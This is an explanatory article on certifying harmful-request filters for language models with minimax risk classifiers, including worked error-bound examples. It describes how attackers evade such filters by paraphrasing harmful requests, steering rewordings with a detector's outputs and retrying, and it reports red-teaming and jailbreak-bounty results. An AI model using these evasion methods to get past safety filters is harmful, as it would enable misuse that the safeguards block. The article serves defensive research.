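# Can a minimax classifier certify a harmful-request filter against rephrased attacks?

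## What does a harmful-request filter do, and what would it mean to certify one?

A harmful-request filter is a classifier that takes the text of each request to a language model and labels the request harmful or benign. The surrounding system blocks requests labeled harmful and passes the rest to the model. Companies that offer language models to the public run these filters to keep people from getting help with, for example, building a biological weapon or breaking into someone else's network.

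A filter can be a small classifier trained on labelled examples, a language model tuned for safety work, such as Meta's Llama Guard, or a general-purpose language model that judges requests by following written instructions (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*). Many filters score how harmful a request looks and block it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests, but also more benign ones.

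Certifying a filter means proving that its error stays below a stated level for every case in a stated set. *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* (2022) describes a method that might provide such a proof. A minimax risk classifier is a decision rule with the smallest worst-case error over a set of probability distributions, and training it also yields an upper bound on that error. For a filter, the bound would be useful only if it still held after attackers reworded their requests. Nobody appears to have published work that uses the method for this purpose.

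### Counting the errors

Suppose that 1,000 requests reach a filter and that 100 of them are harmful. The counts below are invented.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign requests | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| All requests | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the filter passes as benign, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign requests that it blocks, 18 out of 900, or 2%. The 0-1 error is the probability of a wrong label of either sort (a wrong label costs 1, a right one 0), which comes to 38 out of 1,000, or 3.8%. If ρ stands for the share of requests that are harmful, then

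0-1 error = ρ × miss rate + (1 − ρ) × false-alarm rate.

The weight ρ can make the 0-1 error a poor guide to safety. A filter that passed everything would have a miss rate of 100%, but its 0-1 error would be only 10% in this traffic, and 0.1% if one request in a thousand were harmful. Jawad and colleagues also point out that a missed malicious request can expose the system to an attack, while a blocked benign one mostly makes the system less useful. They therefore cap the miss rate and look for the filter that lets the most benign traffic through within that cap. The minimax risk classifier's bound applies to the 0-1 error.

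### What rewording changes

All three rates depend on the distribution of requests and labels, which assigns a probability to every pair of a text and its label. If training requests and later requests are drawn independently from the same distribution, the filter's error on a large held-out sample is close to its error in use. Most guarantees in machine learning start from this assumption.

A rewording attacker changes the distribution of harmful requests but not of benign ones. The attacker replaces a harmful request with a different text that has the same meaning, so the label stays harmful. Harmful requests then come from the attack distribution q, in which texts that almost never occurred in training may be common. A miss rate of 20% on the original distribution therefore puts no limit on the miss rate under q.

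A filter's miss rate can depend heavily on where the violations come from. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tests Llama Guard 3, a filter in production use, on two collections of violations. On a curated set, it missed 15% of violations and had a false-alarm rate of 9%. On AgentDojo, a test suite of malicious instructions planted in the material that AI agents work with, it missed 46% and had a false-alarm rate of 10%. An operator who tracked only complaints from benign users would have noticed almost no difference. The two collections contain different kinds of violation, though, so the increase in misses reflects the change of source in general and cannot be attributed to wording.

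*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests how wording alone affects whether models answer harmful questions. The language model Grok-3 paraphrased questions from a public test set, and the paper counts the questions that drew at least one harmful answer in 100 tries. With the original wording, the share was 11% for Llama-3.1-8B, 5% for Phi-4 and 17% for Qwen2.5-7B. With the most harmful paraphrase of each question, it was 61%, 31% and 64%. The figures come from a subset of 100 questions and measure the models' own refusals, with no filter in front. Using the worst paraphrase is the right comparison for an attacker who can try several and keep the one that works.

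Traffic also changes without attackers, as new users arrive, topics come and go, and slang shifts. This drift is unrelated to the filter's mistakes, so some of the new texts fall where the filter is weak and some where it is strong. An operator can label a recent sample, measure the damage and retrain. Attackers choose rewordings that get past the filter, so their texts concentrate where it is weak, and they change their wording when those weak places change.

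*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) tested a form of steered rewording by running an existing paraphrasing attack separately against each of five detectors of harmful prompts, using the detector's predictions to guide the next paraphrase. On one of the three datasets, three of the five detectors failed to detect the harmful prompts at both attack strengths. Each detector faced a different attack distribution because its own outputs had shaped the attack. Drift, by contrast, can be described as a single new source of prompts that would have been the same whichever filter was in place.

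Repeated tries also help an attacker. Jawad and colleagues allowed up to N tries per attack and counted the attack as successful if the filter passed any of them. One judge, using instructions written by an ordinary prompt optimizer, missed 37% of attacks in the standard test and 80% when the attacker had 40 tries. If the tries were independent, a 37% miss rate would have let 99% of attacks through by the tenth try, so variants of one request evidently tend to succeed or fail together. With another set of instructions, chosen to keep the miss rate below 10%, it stayed at 7% or less through 100 tries. This result is encouraging, but their proof does not cover repeated tries.

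### Three kinds of guarantee

"Certified" can mean quite different things, depending on what the proof ranges over.

A per-request guarantee means that no permitted change to a given request flips the filter's decision. For rewording, the natural set of permitted changes is the rephrasing set S(x), which contains the texts that count as rewordings of request x with the same meaning and label. If the filter provably blocks every text in S(x), the attacker's search method doesn't matter. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) makes this point about its own certificate, which covers harmful prompts with a limited amount of added adversarial text, regardless of the algorithm that produced it.

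S(x) is hard to define for text. For images, the permitted changes can be defined by letting each pixel change by at most some small amount. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that text has no equivalent, and they call defining a tractable and meaningful neighbourhood of a text an open problem. Adding a single "not" can reverse a request, while a complete rewrite can preserve its meaning. They instead define regions among the classifier's internal representations of harmful prompts. This gives a proof a well-defined set to cover but doesn't establish which texts fall inside it.

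A per-distribution guarantee concerns averages. It fixes a set U of distributions and states that the filter's average error stays below some level ε under every one of them:

P(wrong label) ≤ ε whenever requests and labels come from a distribution p in U.

The minimax risk classifier offers a guarantee of this kind. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) states that the bound on the expected error holds when the underlying distribution lies in the uncertainty set U. For the bound to cover reworded attacks, the attack distribution q must therefore lie in U. Even then, the bound applies only to the average error. For the traffic in the table, an error of 3.8% is compatible with the same 20 harmful requests getting through every day.

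A filter's builder has only finitely many labelled requests, and an unlucky sample can make a bad filter look good. A statistical guarantee accounts for this by bounding the error with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. Jawad and colleagues get their bound from the Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard upper limit for a proportion. Given k misses among m harmful requests, the limit is the largest miss rate at which k or fewer misses would occur with probability at least δ. With δ = 0.1, it is about 26% for the 20 misses out of 100 in the table, and would be about 2.3% for no misses out of 100.

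The δ accounts only for bad luck in sampling. Jawad and colleagues say that a shift in the mix of attacks, the users or the judging model can invalidate their certificate, and that it does not cover adaptive attackers. Making δ smaller does not help in these cases, because the later requests no longer come from the source that supplied the sample.

These guarantees can be combined. If someone estimates the set U from training data, U contains the true distribution only with some probability, so the per-distribution bound is guaranteed only with that probability.

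### How companies test filters today

Developers mostly rely on measurement and on red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its flaws. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detail about one family of filters. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), learned from examples that language models generated from written rules about permitted and restricted content. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of red-teaming against an early version, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most of the target questions.

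*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which uses two classifiers. The first needs very little compute. It uses the model's internal activations to check every exchange and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second, which needs more. The system evaluates the reply as well as the request, so it does more than a harmful-request filter in the narrow sense. In a month-long trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries, some perhaps correctly, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of the traffic.

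Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and made roughly 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. A vulnerability is high-risk if the attack gets more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues report the result as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, against 0.019 for the previous generation. That figure is useful for ranking systems, but it is not a miss rate, because it divides the number of successful attack strategies by the number of attempts, and the attempts come from whoever happened to take part.

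*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer check, in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier supplies the reference labels, so harmful conversations that both fail to flag do not count as misses.

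Red-teaming is becoming automated. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method that finds at least as much as all its bug bounty participants combined, and it declared the goal met in October 2026. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports results for the system, called Anvil. In one bounty on a biosafety classifier, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe flaw on one of eight questions and weaker flaws on three others. Anvil was tested on the same eight questions against three generations of the classifier. It found a more severe flaw than the humans had in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched them in the other.

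### Why a failed search proves little

Kezins and colleagues write that red-teaming establishes "only the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks ...". A certificate is a statement about every case in a set, whereas red-teaming checks only some of them, and which ones depends on the red-teamer's habits and patience.

One could try to turn the search into a statistical guarantee. If all 198,000 attempts on the newer Anthropic system had failed, and if they were independent draws from one source of attacks, then we could say with 95% confidence that the source's success rate per attempt was below about 1.5 in 100,000. At that rate, the roughly 132,000 requests that Anvil sent in one of the campaigns 智东西 describes would still be enough for two expected successes. The limit also wouldn't apply to another attacker with different tools, whose attempts would come from a different distribution.

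Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of these classifiers, and none of their jailbreaks got all the target questions answered in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for that version, though it took them substantial effort and automated tools. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public challenge with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, in which one team passed every level with a universal jailbreak. Government testers from the United States and Britain found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Long searches make attacks harder,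 and developers can fix the vulnerabilities they find, but the number of remaining attacks is still unknown.

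## How does a minimax risk classifier find its rule and its error bound?

A minimax risk classifier starts from averages measured on labelled requests. Its uncertainty set U contains every distribution of requests and labels whose averages are close to the measured ones. The classifier uses the rule with the smallest worst-case 0-1 error over U, and that error is the bound R̄. Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020) introduced the method for finite sets of inputs in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*. *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* extended it to infinite sets and supplied most of the theory.

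In an invented example, an upstream detector reads each request and either flags it or doesn't. The filter's builder has 5,000 requests labelled harmful and 5,000 labelled benign. The detector flagged 4,850 of the harmful requests and left 4,850 of the benign ones unflagged, so it matched the label 97% of the time in each class. The builder wants a rule that uses the flag to decide whether to block or pass a request, and a bound on that rule's error.

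### Describing traffic by averages

The feature mapping Φ turns a request x and a label y into m bounded numbers. In the example, m is 1, and Φ(x, y) is +1 if the flag and the label agree (flagged and harmful, or unflagged and benign) and −1 if they disagree. Because Φ takes the label as an input, anyone can compute it for both possible labels of a new request, getting +1 for one and −1 for the other.

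A real filter would need many more features. The usual construction takes D measurements of the text, such as whether certain words occur or how strongly units in a neural network activate. It puts them in the part of the vector reserved for label y and fills the part for the other label with zeros, so with two labels, m = 2D. The average of one feature might be the share of all traffic that both mentions a pathogen and is harmful.

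The mean vector τ holds the average of each feature over the n labelled requests:

τ = (1/n) Σ Φ(xᵢ, yᵢ).

For the flag, 9,700 agreements and 300 disagreements give τ = (9,700 − 300) / 10,000 = 0.94. The uncertainty set is then

U = { p : |E_p[Φ] − τ| ≤ λ },

where E_p[Φ] is the average of the features under the distribution p, and the inequality must hold for every feature separately. The confidence vector λ sets how far each average may stray from its estimate.

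U restricts only these averages. In the flag example, it includes distributions in which every request is benign and others in which none of the 10,000 original texts recurs, as long as the flag and label still agree often enough.

### Choosing λ

The true distribution of requests and labels is far too complicated to estimate, but whether U contains it depends only on whether m averages lie within λ of their estimates. If λ comes from confidence intervals that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, then U contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. The builder chooses δ, which is why *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* calls the confidence tunable. A smaller δ requires a larger λ, which makes U bigger and the error bound higher.

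Theorem 4 of that paper gives formulas for λ. The simplest uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent bounded numbers is likely to fall from its expected value. If every feature lies between −C and C,

λ = C √(2 ln(2m/δ) / n).

With C = 1, m = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, λ is 0.027. U then contains every distribution in which the flag and the label agree between 95.6% and 98.4% of the time.

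The width of the intervals depends on the logarithm of the number of features, so extra features widen them only slowly. With 1,000 features and the same 10,000 requests, λ would be 0.046. Each feature also adds a constraint that can remove distributions from U, so a builder can often use a great many. Halving λ, however, takes four times as many labelled requests.

Another formula in Theorem 4 uses each feature's sample variance and gives narrower intervals for features that rarely change value. The flag agrees with the label so often that its variance is only 0.116, and this formula gives a λ of about 0.022.

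Both formulas assume that the builder chose the features before seeing the requests used to estimate τ. If someone trains a neural network on those requests and uses its last layer as the features, the network may have fitted accidents of the sample, and the averages will then look more reliable than they are. Theorem 4 has a third formula for this case, with a term for how flexible the whole family of candidate features is. Estimating τ from fresh requests would also solve the problem.

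In practice, researchers often treat λ as a setting to tune. The experiments in *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* mostly set it to 0.3 standard errors of each average. For a single feature, an interval that narrow contains the true average only about 24% of the time. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* sets λ to a multiple of each feature's standard deviation and calls the multiplier a regularization parameter. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) sets λ to 1/√n in all its experiments.

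A small λ can produce a better trained rule, because a λ that works for any distribution with high probability is usually much larger than the actual error in τ. But R̄ is then only an estimate of the error, without the 1 − δ guarantee. Anyone who wants to call R̄ a certificate has to check how the builder chose λ.

A larger λ can also account for wrong labels. Mazuelas and Álvarez analyse training data in which an adversary may have flipped labels in any pattern, and show how the damage depends on the overall share of wrong labels. In the flag example, if up to 1% of labels are wrong, the true average could differ from the measured one by a further 0.02. Adding that to λ raises the bound by one percentage point. This adversary changes the labels and leaves the texts alone, while a rewording attacker does the reverse.

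### From the worst case to a training problem

A rule h assigns label y to request x with probability h(y|x). For an ordinary deterministic filter, this probability is always 0 or 1. The probability of a wrong label on a request whose true label is y is 1 − h(y|x), so the minimax risk classifier solves

R̄ = min over h of max over p in U of E_p[1 − h(y|x)].

Searching directly for h and p is impractical because both range over functions of every possible text. The method instead gives each feature a weight and collects the weights in a vector μ. The score of label y for request x is Φ(x, y)ᵀμ, the weighted sum of the features.

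Suppose that some number ν satisfies h(y|x) ≥ Φ(x, y)ᵀμ − ν for every text and label. Averaging over any distribution p in U gives

E_p[1 − h(y|x)] ≤ 1 − E_p[Φ]ᵀμ + ν ≤ 1 − τᵀμ + λᵀ|μ| + ν.

The second step uses the definition of U. Each feature's average under p differs from its entry in τ by at most the matching entry in λ, so the average score can fall below τᵀμ by at most λᵀ|μ|. The right-hand side does not depend on p, so it bounds the error under every distribution in U.

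The next task is to make ν as small as possible. For any text, the probabilities h(y|x) of the labels in a set C add up to at most 1. Adding the condition on ν over the labels in C and rearranging shows that ν must be at least (Σ Φ(x, y)ᵀμ − 1) / |C|, where |C| is the number of labels in C. The smallest ν that works for all texts is therefore

φ(μ) = max over x and C of (Σ_{y in C} Φ(x, y)ᵀμ − 1) / |C|,

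with C ranging over the non-empty sets of labels. Putting φ(μ) in place of ν gives the training problem:

minimise over μ: 1 − τᵀμ + φ(μ) + λᵀ|μ|.

This argument shows only that the result is a valid bound. *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* proves in Theorem 2 that the minimum equals R̄, so no rule has a smaller worst-case error over U. The theorem needs a mild technical condition. If the filter accepts texts only up to some fixed length, it has finitely many possible inputs, and the condition holds whenever U isn't empty. U is never empty if τ is the sample average, because it then contains the sample's own distribution.

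The term τᵀμ is the average score of the correct label in the sample. A higher average lowers the bound, so training pushes the weights to increase it. Maximizing this term alone would push the weights towards infinity.

The term φ(μ) limits the weights. Added to the 1 at the start of the formula, it gives the largest value, over all texts and all sets of labels C, of the average score of the labels in C plus 1 − 1/|C|. Here 1 − 1/|C| is the lowest error any rule can achieve when all the labels in C are equally likely. Fathony, Asif and colleagues (2018), in *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification*, derive the same maximum over sets of labels for a related method. A harmful-request filter has only three sets to check for each text: harmful, benign, and both together.

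The term λᵀ|μ| penalizes weight on features whose averages are uncertain. These features have a large λ, so training often sets their weights to exactly zero. Many learning methods include a penalty of this form and choose its strength by trial and error. Here the strength can be set directly from the confidence intervals.

### Solving the flag example

With a single feature, μ is a single number. For every request, the label that agrees with the flag scores μ and the other label scores −μ. The two scores therefore average 0, and φ(μ) is the larger of |μ| − 1 and −1/2. With τ = 0.94 and λ = 0.027, the objective takes the following values.

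| μ | 1 − τμ | φ(μ) | λ\|μ\| | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | −0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.765 | −0.500 | 0.007 | 0.272 |
| 0.5 | 0.530 | −0.500 | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| 0.75 | 0.295 | −0.250 | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.087 |

At μ = 0 the rule ignores the flag and tosses a coin, so its error is 50% under any distribution. As μ grows to 1/2, the rule follows the flag with probability 1/2 + μ and the bound falls steadily. Beyond 1/2 the rule already follows the flag every time. A larger weight can't improve it, and the bound computed from that weight only gets looser. The minimum is at μ = 1/2, where

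R̄ = (1 − τ + λ) / 2 = (1 − 0.94 + 0.027) / 2 ≈ 4.4%.

The general formula in Mazuelas and Álvarez gives the same answer. They write the two labels as −1 and +1 and use features that multiply the label by the output of a simple rule, as the flag feature does. With one such rule, their training problem is to minimize 1/2 − τμ + λ|μ| over μ from −1/2 to 1/2, and the minimum is again at μ = 1/2.

The flag was wrong on 3% of the sample, and the remaining 1.4 percentage points of the bound are λ/2, the allowance for sampling error. With unlimited data, λ would shrink to zero and the bound would approach 3%, but lowering it further would require better features.

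The method is more elaborate than this one-feature problem requires. The Clopper–Pearson limit, applied to 300 errors in 10,000 requests, gives an upper bound of about 3.3% at the same confidence. It uses the exact distribution of the error count, whereas Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the feature. The minimax approach is more useful when there are many features and the builder doesn't know in advance which combination to follow.

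### The randomized rule and the deterministic rule

Once training has found the best weights μ*, the classifier computes Φ(x, y)ᵀμ* − φ(μ*) for each possible label y of a new request x and replaces negative values with zero. It then divides the results by their sum to get the probability of each label. If all of them are zero, it gives every label the same probability. In the flag example, the label that agrees with the flag gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and the other gets −1/2 + 1/2 = 0, so the rule blocks every flagged request and passes the rest.

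With more features, the probabilities usually lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the rule chooses a label at random using those probabilities. Someone could therefore resend the same harmful request until the filter let it through. An operator would probably prefer the deterministic version, which always chooses the label with the higher score.

R̄ bounds the error of the randomized rule, and the deterministic rule can do worse. Whenever the deterministic rule is wrong, the randomized rule is wrong with probability at least 1/2, so the deterministic rule's error is at most twice the randomized rule's. Mazuelas and Álvarez note that in practice the deterministic rule is often at least as accurate. That isn't guaranteed, so to certify the deterministic rule, the builder must either double R̄ or compute a separate bound.

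### Bounding the error of an existing filter

Theorem 5 in *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* provides that separate bound, and it applies to any fixed rule, whatever method produced it. The rule h is now given, so there is no choice of h left to make ν small, and ν has to be as large as the rule requires. The bound is the minimum over μ of

1 − τᵀμ + max over x and y of { Φ(x, y)ᵀμ − h(y|x) } + λᵀ|μ|.

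This problem is also convex, so any local minimum an algorithm finds is a global minimum. Solving a similar problem gives a lower bound on the error. For the rule that follows the flag, the lower bound is 1.6% and the upper bound is 4.4%, compared with an error of 3% in the sample.

A builder can also use the theorem to train with a small λ and certify with a large one. With λ at 0.3 standard errors, the flag example has an R̄ of 3.05%, which lacks the 95% guarantee. The trained rule still follows the flag, and Theorem 5 with λ = 0.027 gives it a bound of 4.4% with the guarantee.

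The bound for a fixed rule also applies to a filter a company already uses, but computing the maximum over x and y requires knowing what the filter does with every possible text. In the flag example, the decision depends only on the flag, which is part of Φ, so there are only four combinations of flag and label to check. If Φ consisted of word counts and the filter were a large language model, two texts with the same counts could get different decisions. The maximum would have to allow for the worse decision each time, and the bound could easily become useless. To certify an existing filter this way, the builder would want to include the filter's own output among the features.

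The features also have to constrain whatever the rule relies on. A filter that blocks everything has an error of 50% in the sample, because half the requests are benign. With the flag as the only feature, Theorem 5 gives this filter a bound of 100%, because U contains distributions in which every request is benign and the flag is nearly always down, so the filter is always wrong. A feature that recorded the share of harmful requests would exclude these distributions.

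### Why the method needs no surrogate loss

Most classifiers are trained to minimise something other than their number of mistakes, because that number is hard to minimise. Farnia and Tse (2016) explain in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* that finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes on a training sample is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. A small change in the weights usually changes no labels, so the error count gives an algorithm little indication of how to adjust them.

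The standard remedy is a surrogate loss, a smoother stand-in for the error. Support vector machines, for example, use the hinge loss max{0, 1 − z}, where z is positive when the rule gets the label right and larger when the margin is wider. A correctly labelled request with z = 0.2 still adds 0.8 to the loss. Minimising the hinge loss often produces a good classifier, but the minimum loss can be far above the classifier's error rate.

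A minimax risk classifier can minimize the worst-case error itself because it allows randomized rules. The expected error E_p[1 − h(y|x)] is linear in the probabilities h(y|x) and, for a fixed rule, linear in p. Mixing two randomized rules gives another randomized rule, and mixing two distributions in U gives another distribution in U. Under these conditions, von Neumann's minimax theorem and its extensions allow swapping the minimum over rules with the maximum over distributions, and the problem becomes convex. Deterministic rules alone would not meet these conditions, because choosing between two of them by coin toss gives a randomized rule.

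The builder also doesn't need to choose a family of rules in advance, such as all linear classifiers, because the minimum is taken over every possible rule. Theorem 2 shows that a rule built from weighted sums of the features is among the best. This makes the choice of features more important, since it determines both U and the form of the rule.

### Searching over every possible text

The definition of φ contains a maximum over all possible texts. This maximum is easy to compute in the flag example, because a text can only be flagged or unflagged. It is usually hard to compute with hundreds of features, so software for the method takes the maximum over the training texts instead. The problem then becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. It has 2m + 1 variables and, for a filter with two labels, three constraints per training text. With 1,000 features and 10,000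 requests, that makes 2,001 variables and 30,000 constraints. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* presents a method that solves such problems up to ten times faster by starting with a few constraints and features and adding others only when they matter.

Using only the training texts can make φ, and therefore the bound, too small. *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* proves a correction for this (Theorem 9) that shrinks as the number of texts grows. With as few texts as in the flag example, the correction would be about 1.6, which would leave no usable guarantee because an error rate can't exceed 1. The paper's experiments are much more encouraging, since on two public datasets, with 48,842 and 17,898 examples, the bounds computed from random subsets quickly approached those computed from all the examples.

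Both the theorem and the experiments assume that the texts used for φ come from the same source as the texts the filter will face. Rewording breaks this assumption, because an attacker can look for texts whose features differ from anything in the sample. To cover such texts, a builder could take the maximum over every combination of values the features could have. The bound would then be higher, but it would rely on the range of the features and not on which texts people send.

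### Earlier methods that fixed the texts

Minimising the worst-case 0-1 error is an older idea than minimax risk classifiers. It was already used both by Farnia and Tse and by Fathony and colleagues, who built on conference papers from 2015 onwards. Their sets of distributions have an additional constraint that the distribution of inputs must equal that of the training sample, so only the labels may vary. In the game that Fathony and colleagues describe, an imaginary opponent assigns label probabilities to each training input but must match the averages of the features.

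This constraint simplifies training by replacing the maximum φ(μ) with the average of φ(μ, x) over the training texts. For two labels, training then minimises the sample average of max{0, (1 − z)/2, −z}, which Farnia and Tse call the minimax hinge loss, plus a penalty on the weights. Here z is the margin. The methods therefore start from the true 0-1 error but end up minimising a surrogate loss, which is derived from the problem rather than chosen by hand. Farnia and Tse's classifier matched or beat five other methods on four of six small public datasets.

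However, these sets cannot contain the true distribution. A sample of 10,000 different requests gives each one probability 1/10,000 and every other text probability zero. Real users constantly send requests outside the sample, so those texts have positive probability under the true distribution. Mazuelas and colleagues point out that this holds for any finite number of samples, and that these methods therefore provide no bound on the error at training time.

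A method with fixed texts can report the same number as one that uses the larger set U. In the flag example, φ(μ, x) is the same for every text, so its average equals its maximum and both methods report 4.4%. But the fixed-text method's set covers only different ways of labelling the 10,000 texts in the sample, so its number applies to new requests only if someone shows that it also holds over U. In general, the fixed-text value is at most R̄, because its set is part of U, and a smaller value could be mistaken for a better guarantee.

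Farnia and Tse do prove a result about new data. It limits how far the trained rule's worst-case error can exceed the best rule's, when both are measured over a set centred on the true distribution. The limit is proportional to 1/(ε√n), where ε plays the same role as λ. *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* points out that ε normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so more data does little to improve the limit. In the flag example, the limit is about 3.5, which is no restriction because an error rate can't exceed 1.

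The more recent *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) requires the distribution of inputs to equal the true one, whereas earlier methods required it to equal the sample. Its set of distributions can therefore contain the true distribution. The method also replaces the 0-1 error with a family of losses that lie between it and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training neural networks, which allows deep networks to be trained efficiently. Every loss in the family is at least as large as the 0-1 error, so the worst-case loss is still an upper bound on the error. The bound is looser, however, by an amount that depends on the loss and can be large for losses near cross-entropy.

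For a harmful-request filter, a set that fixes the input distribution to the true one fixes it to the traffic the filter was built for. Rewording changes that distribution, so the attack distribution q lies outside such a set even if every average in τ stays the same. The set U of a minimax risk classifier does not fix the input distribution, so it can contain q, provided that rewording keeps the feature averages within λ of τ.

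## How tight is the bound, and does it limit missed harmful requests?

In the flag example, the bound of 4.4% is close to the 3% error in the sample. A real filter would combine hundreds or thousands of features, and its bound could be much looser. The bound also covers misses and false alarms together, while a filter's operator mainly needs a limit on misses.

### How close the bounds came to the errors

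*Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* tests the method on 12 public datasets, including records of credit applicants, heart patients and possible pulsars. None of the datasets consists of text. Each has between 270 and 48,842 examples, and each example is described by 3 to 41 numbers. The experiments turn these numbers into random Fourier features. Each feature is the cosine or sine of a randomly weighted sum of the numbers, so it lies between −1 and 1. A weighted sum of many such features can approximate very complicated rules.

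The researchers compared the bounds with measured errors on the ten smaller datasets, none with more than 1,055 examples. They split each dataset at random 20 times, trained on 80% of it and measured the error on the rest. The bound differed from the error by about 5 percentage points for the randomized rule and about 10 for the deterministic one. On average, the randomized rule was wrong on 20% of test examples and the deterministic rule on 17%, about the same as a support vector machine tuned by cross-validation. A gap of 5 points is modest next to an error of 20%, but it would give a filter that is wrong 1% of the time a bound of 6%.

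The researchers also computed two other kinds of bound. PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a classifier drawn at random from a distribution over classifiers, were much looser. Wasserstein bounds take the worst case over all distributions within a chosen radius of the sample, where distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. At a radius of 0.003, taken from earlier work, these bounds were unreliable, and the right radius varied even between datasets of similar size. The minimax method needed less tuning, since a λ of 0.3 standard errors worked for all the datasets.

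The comparison with PAC-Bayes is somewhat unfair, because PAC-Bayes bounds hold with a stated confidence, whereas a λ of 0.3 standard errors makes R̄ only an estimate. The experiments also took the maximum in φ over the training examples alone, without the correction a proof would need. A certified bound would therefore have been more than five points from the error.

### Why the best λ for training is too small to certify

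Theorem 7 in the same paper shows what happens when λ is too small. If τ∞ stands for the true averages of the features, the trained rule satisfies

error ≤ R̄ + (|τ∞ − τ| − λ)ᵀ|μ*|.

When every entry of λ is at least as large as the actual error in τ, the last term can't be positive, so R̄ is a valid bound. If any entry is smaller, R̄ may be too low, but by no more than the shortfall multiplied by the weights.

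The right-hand side is lowest when λ equals the actual error in τ, which the builder doesn't know. For a single average, this error is typically about 0.8 standard errors. A λ that covers 2,000 averages at once with 95% confidence has to be about 4.2 standard errors, because a few of the 2,000 estimates will be unusually far off and nobody knows which. Training with such a λ penalizes every feature as though its estimate were that far off, so useful features lose weight or drop out and the rule gets worse.

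An experiment tested this on the two largest datasets, using 1,000 training examples and treating the full-dataset averages as the true ones. Rules trained with λ based on standard errors did about as well as rules trained with λ set to the actual error in τ. Setting λ to the actual error gave the lowest valid bound, but smaller values could give a more accurate rule.

Theorem 5 can certify a rule trained with a small λ by using a larger one, λ_δ, that holds with confidence 1 − δ. There is also a shortcut that only adds a correction to R̄:

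error ≤ R̄ + (λ_δ − λ)ᵀ|μ*|, with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the flag example, the correction is (0.027 − 0.001)/2, or 1.3 percentage points. Adding it to the uncertified 3.05% gives the same 4.4% as before. With many features, Theorem 5 takes more computation but gives a tighter bound.

### What language-model features would cost

Suppose a filter uses a language model's internal activations as its features. There are 4,096 of them, a common width for a mid-sized model, and each is scaled to lie between −1 and 1. With two labels, m is 8,192. For δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding formula gives a λ of about 0.050 with 10,000 labelled requests and about 0.005 with 1,000,000.

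The allowance for sampling error in the bound is λᵀ|μ|, so it also depends on the weights. If the weights' absolute values sum to 10, the allowance is 0.5 with 10,000 labelled requests and 0.05 with 1,000,000. An allowance of 0.5 makes the bound useless, because a coin toss already guarantees an error of 50%. Reducing the allowance to 0.01 would take about 25 million labelled requests.

The total of 10 is only an assumption, and in the flag example the total is 0.5. Rescaling the features can't reduce the allowance, because halving every feature halves λ but doubles the weights needed. Using fewer features doesn't help much by itself, since with 50 activations instead of 4,096, λ would still be 0.041 for 10,000 requests. Low-variance features help more. If each activation had a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula based on sample variances would give a λ of 0.017, and the allowance would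 fall from 0.5 to 0.17.

Putting nearly all the weight on one good feature helps most. A builder could train a classifier on one set of requests and use its output as the only feature on a fresh set. If that output behaved like the flag, the allowance would be 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 requests. But this gives up most of what the minimax method offers, which is finding a good combination of features and bounding its error in one step.

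Having many features also makes φ harder to compute. The correction for taking the maximum over a sample of texts grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. With 8,192 features, a total weight of 10 and a million sampled texts, the correction would be about 120. The flag example's correction of 1.6 was already too large to be useful.

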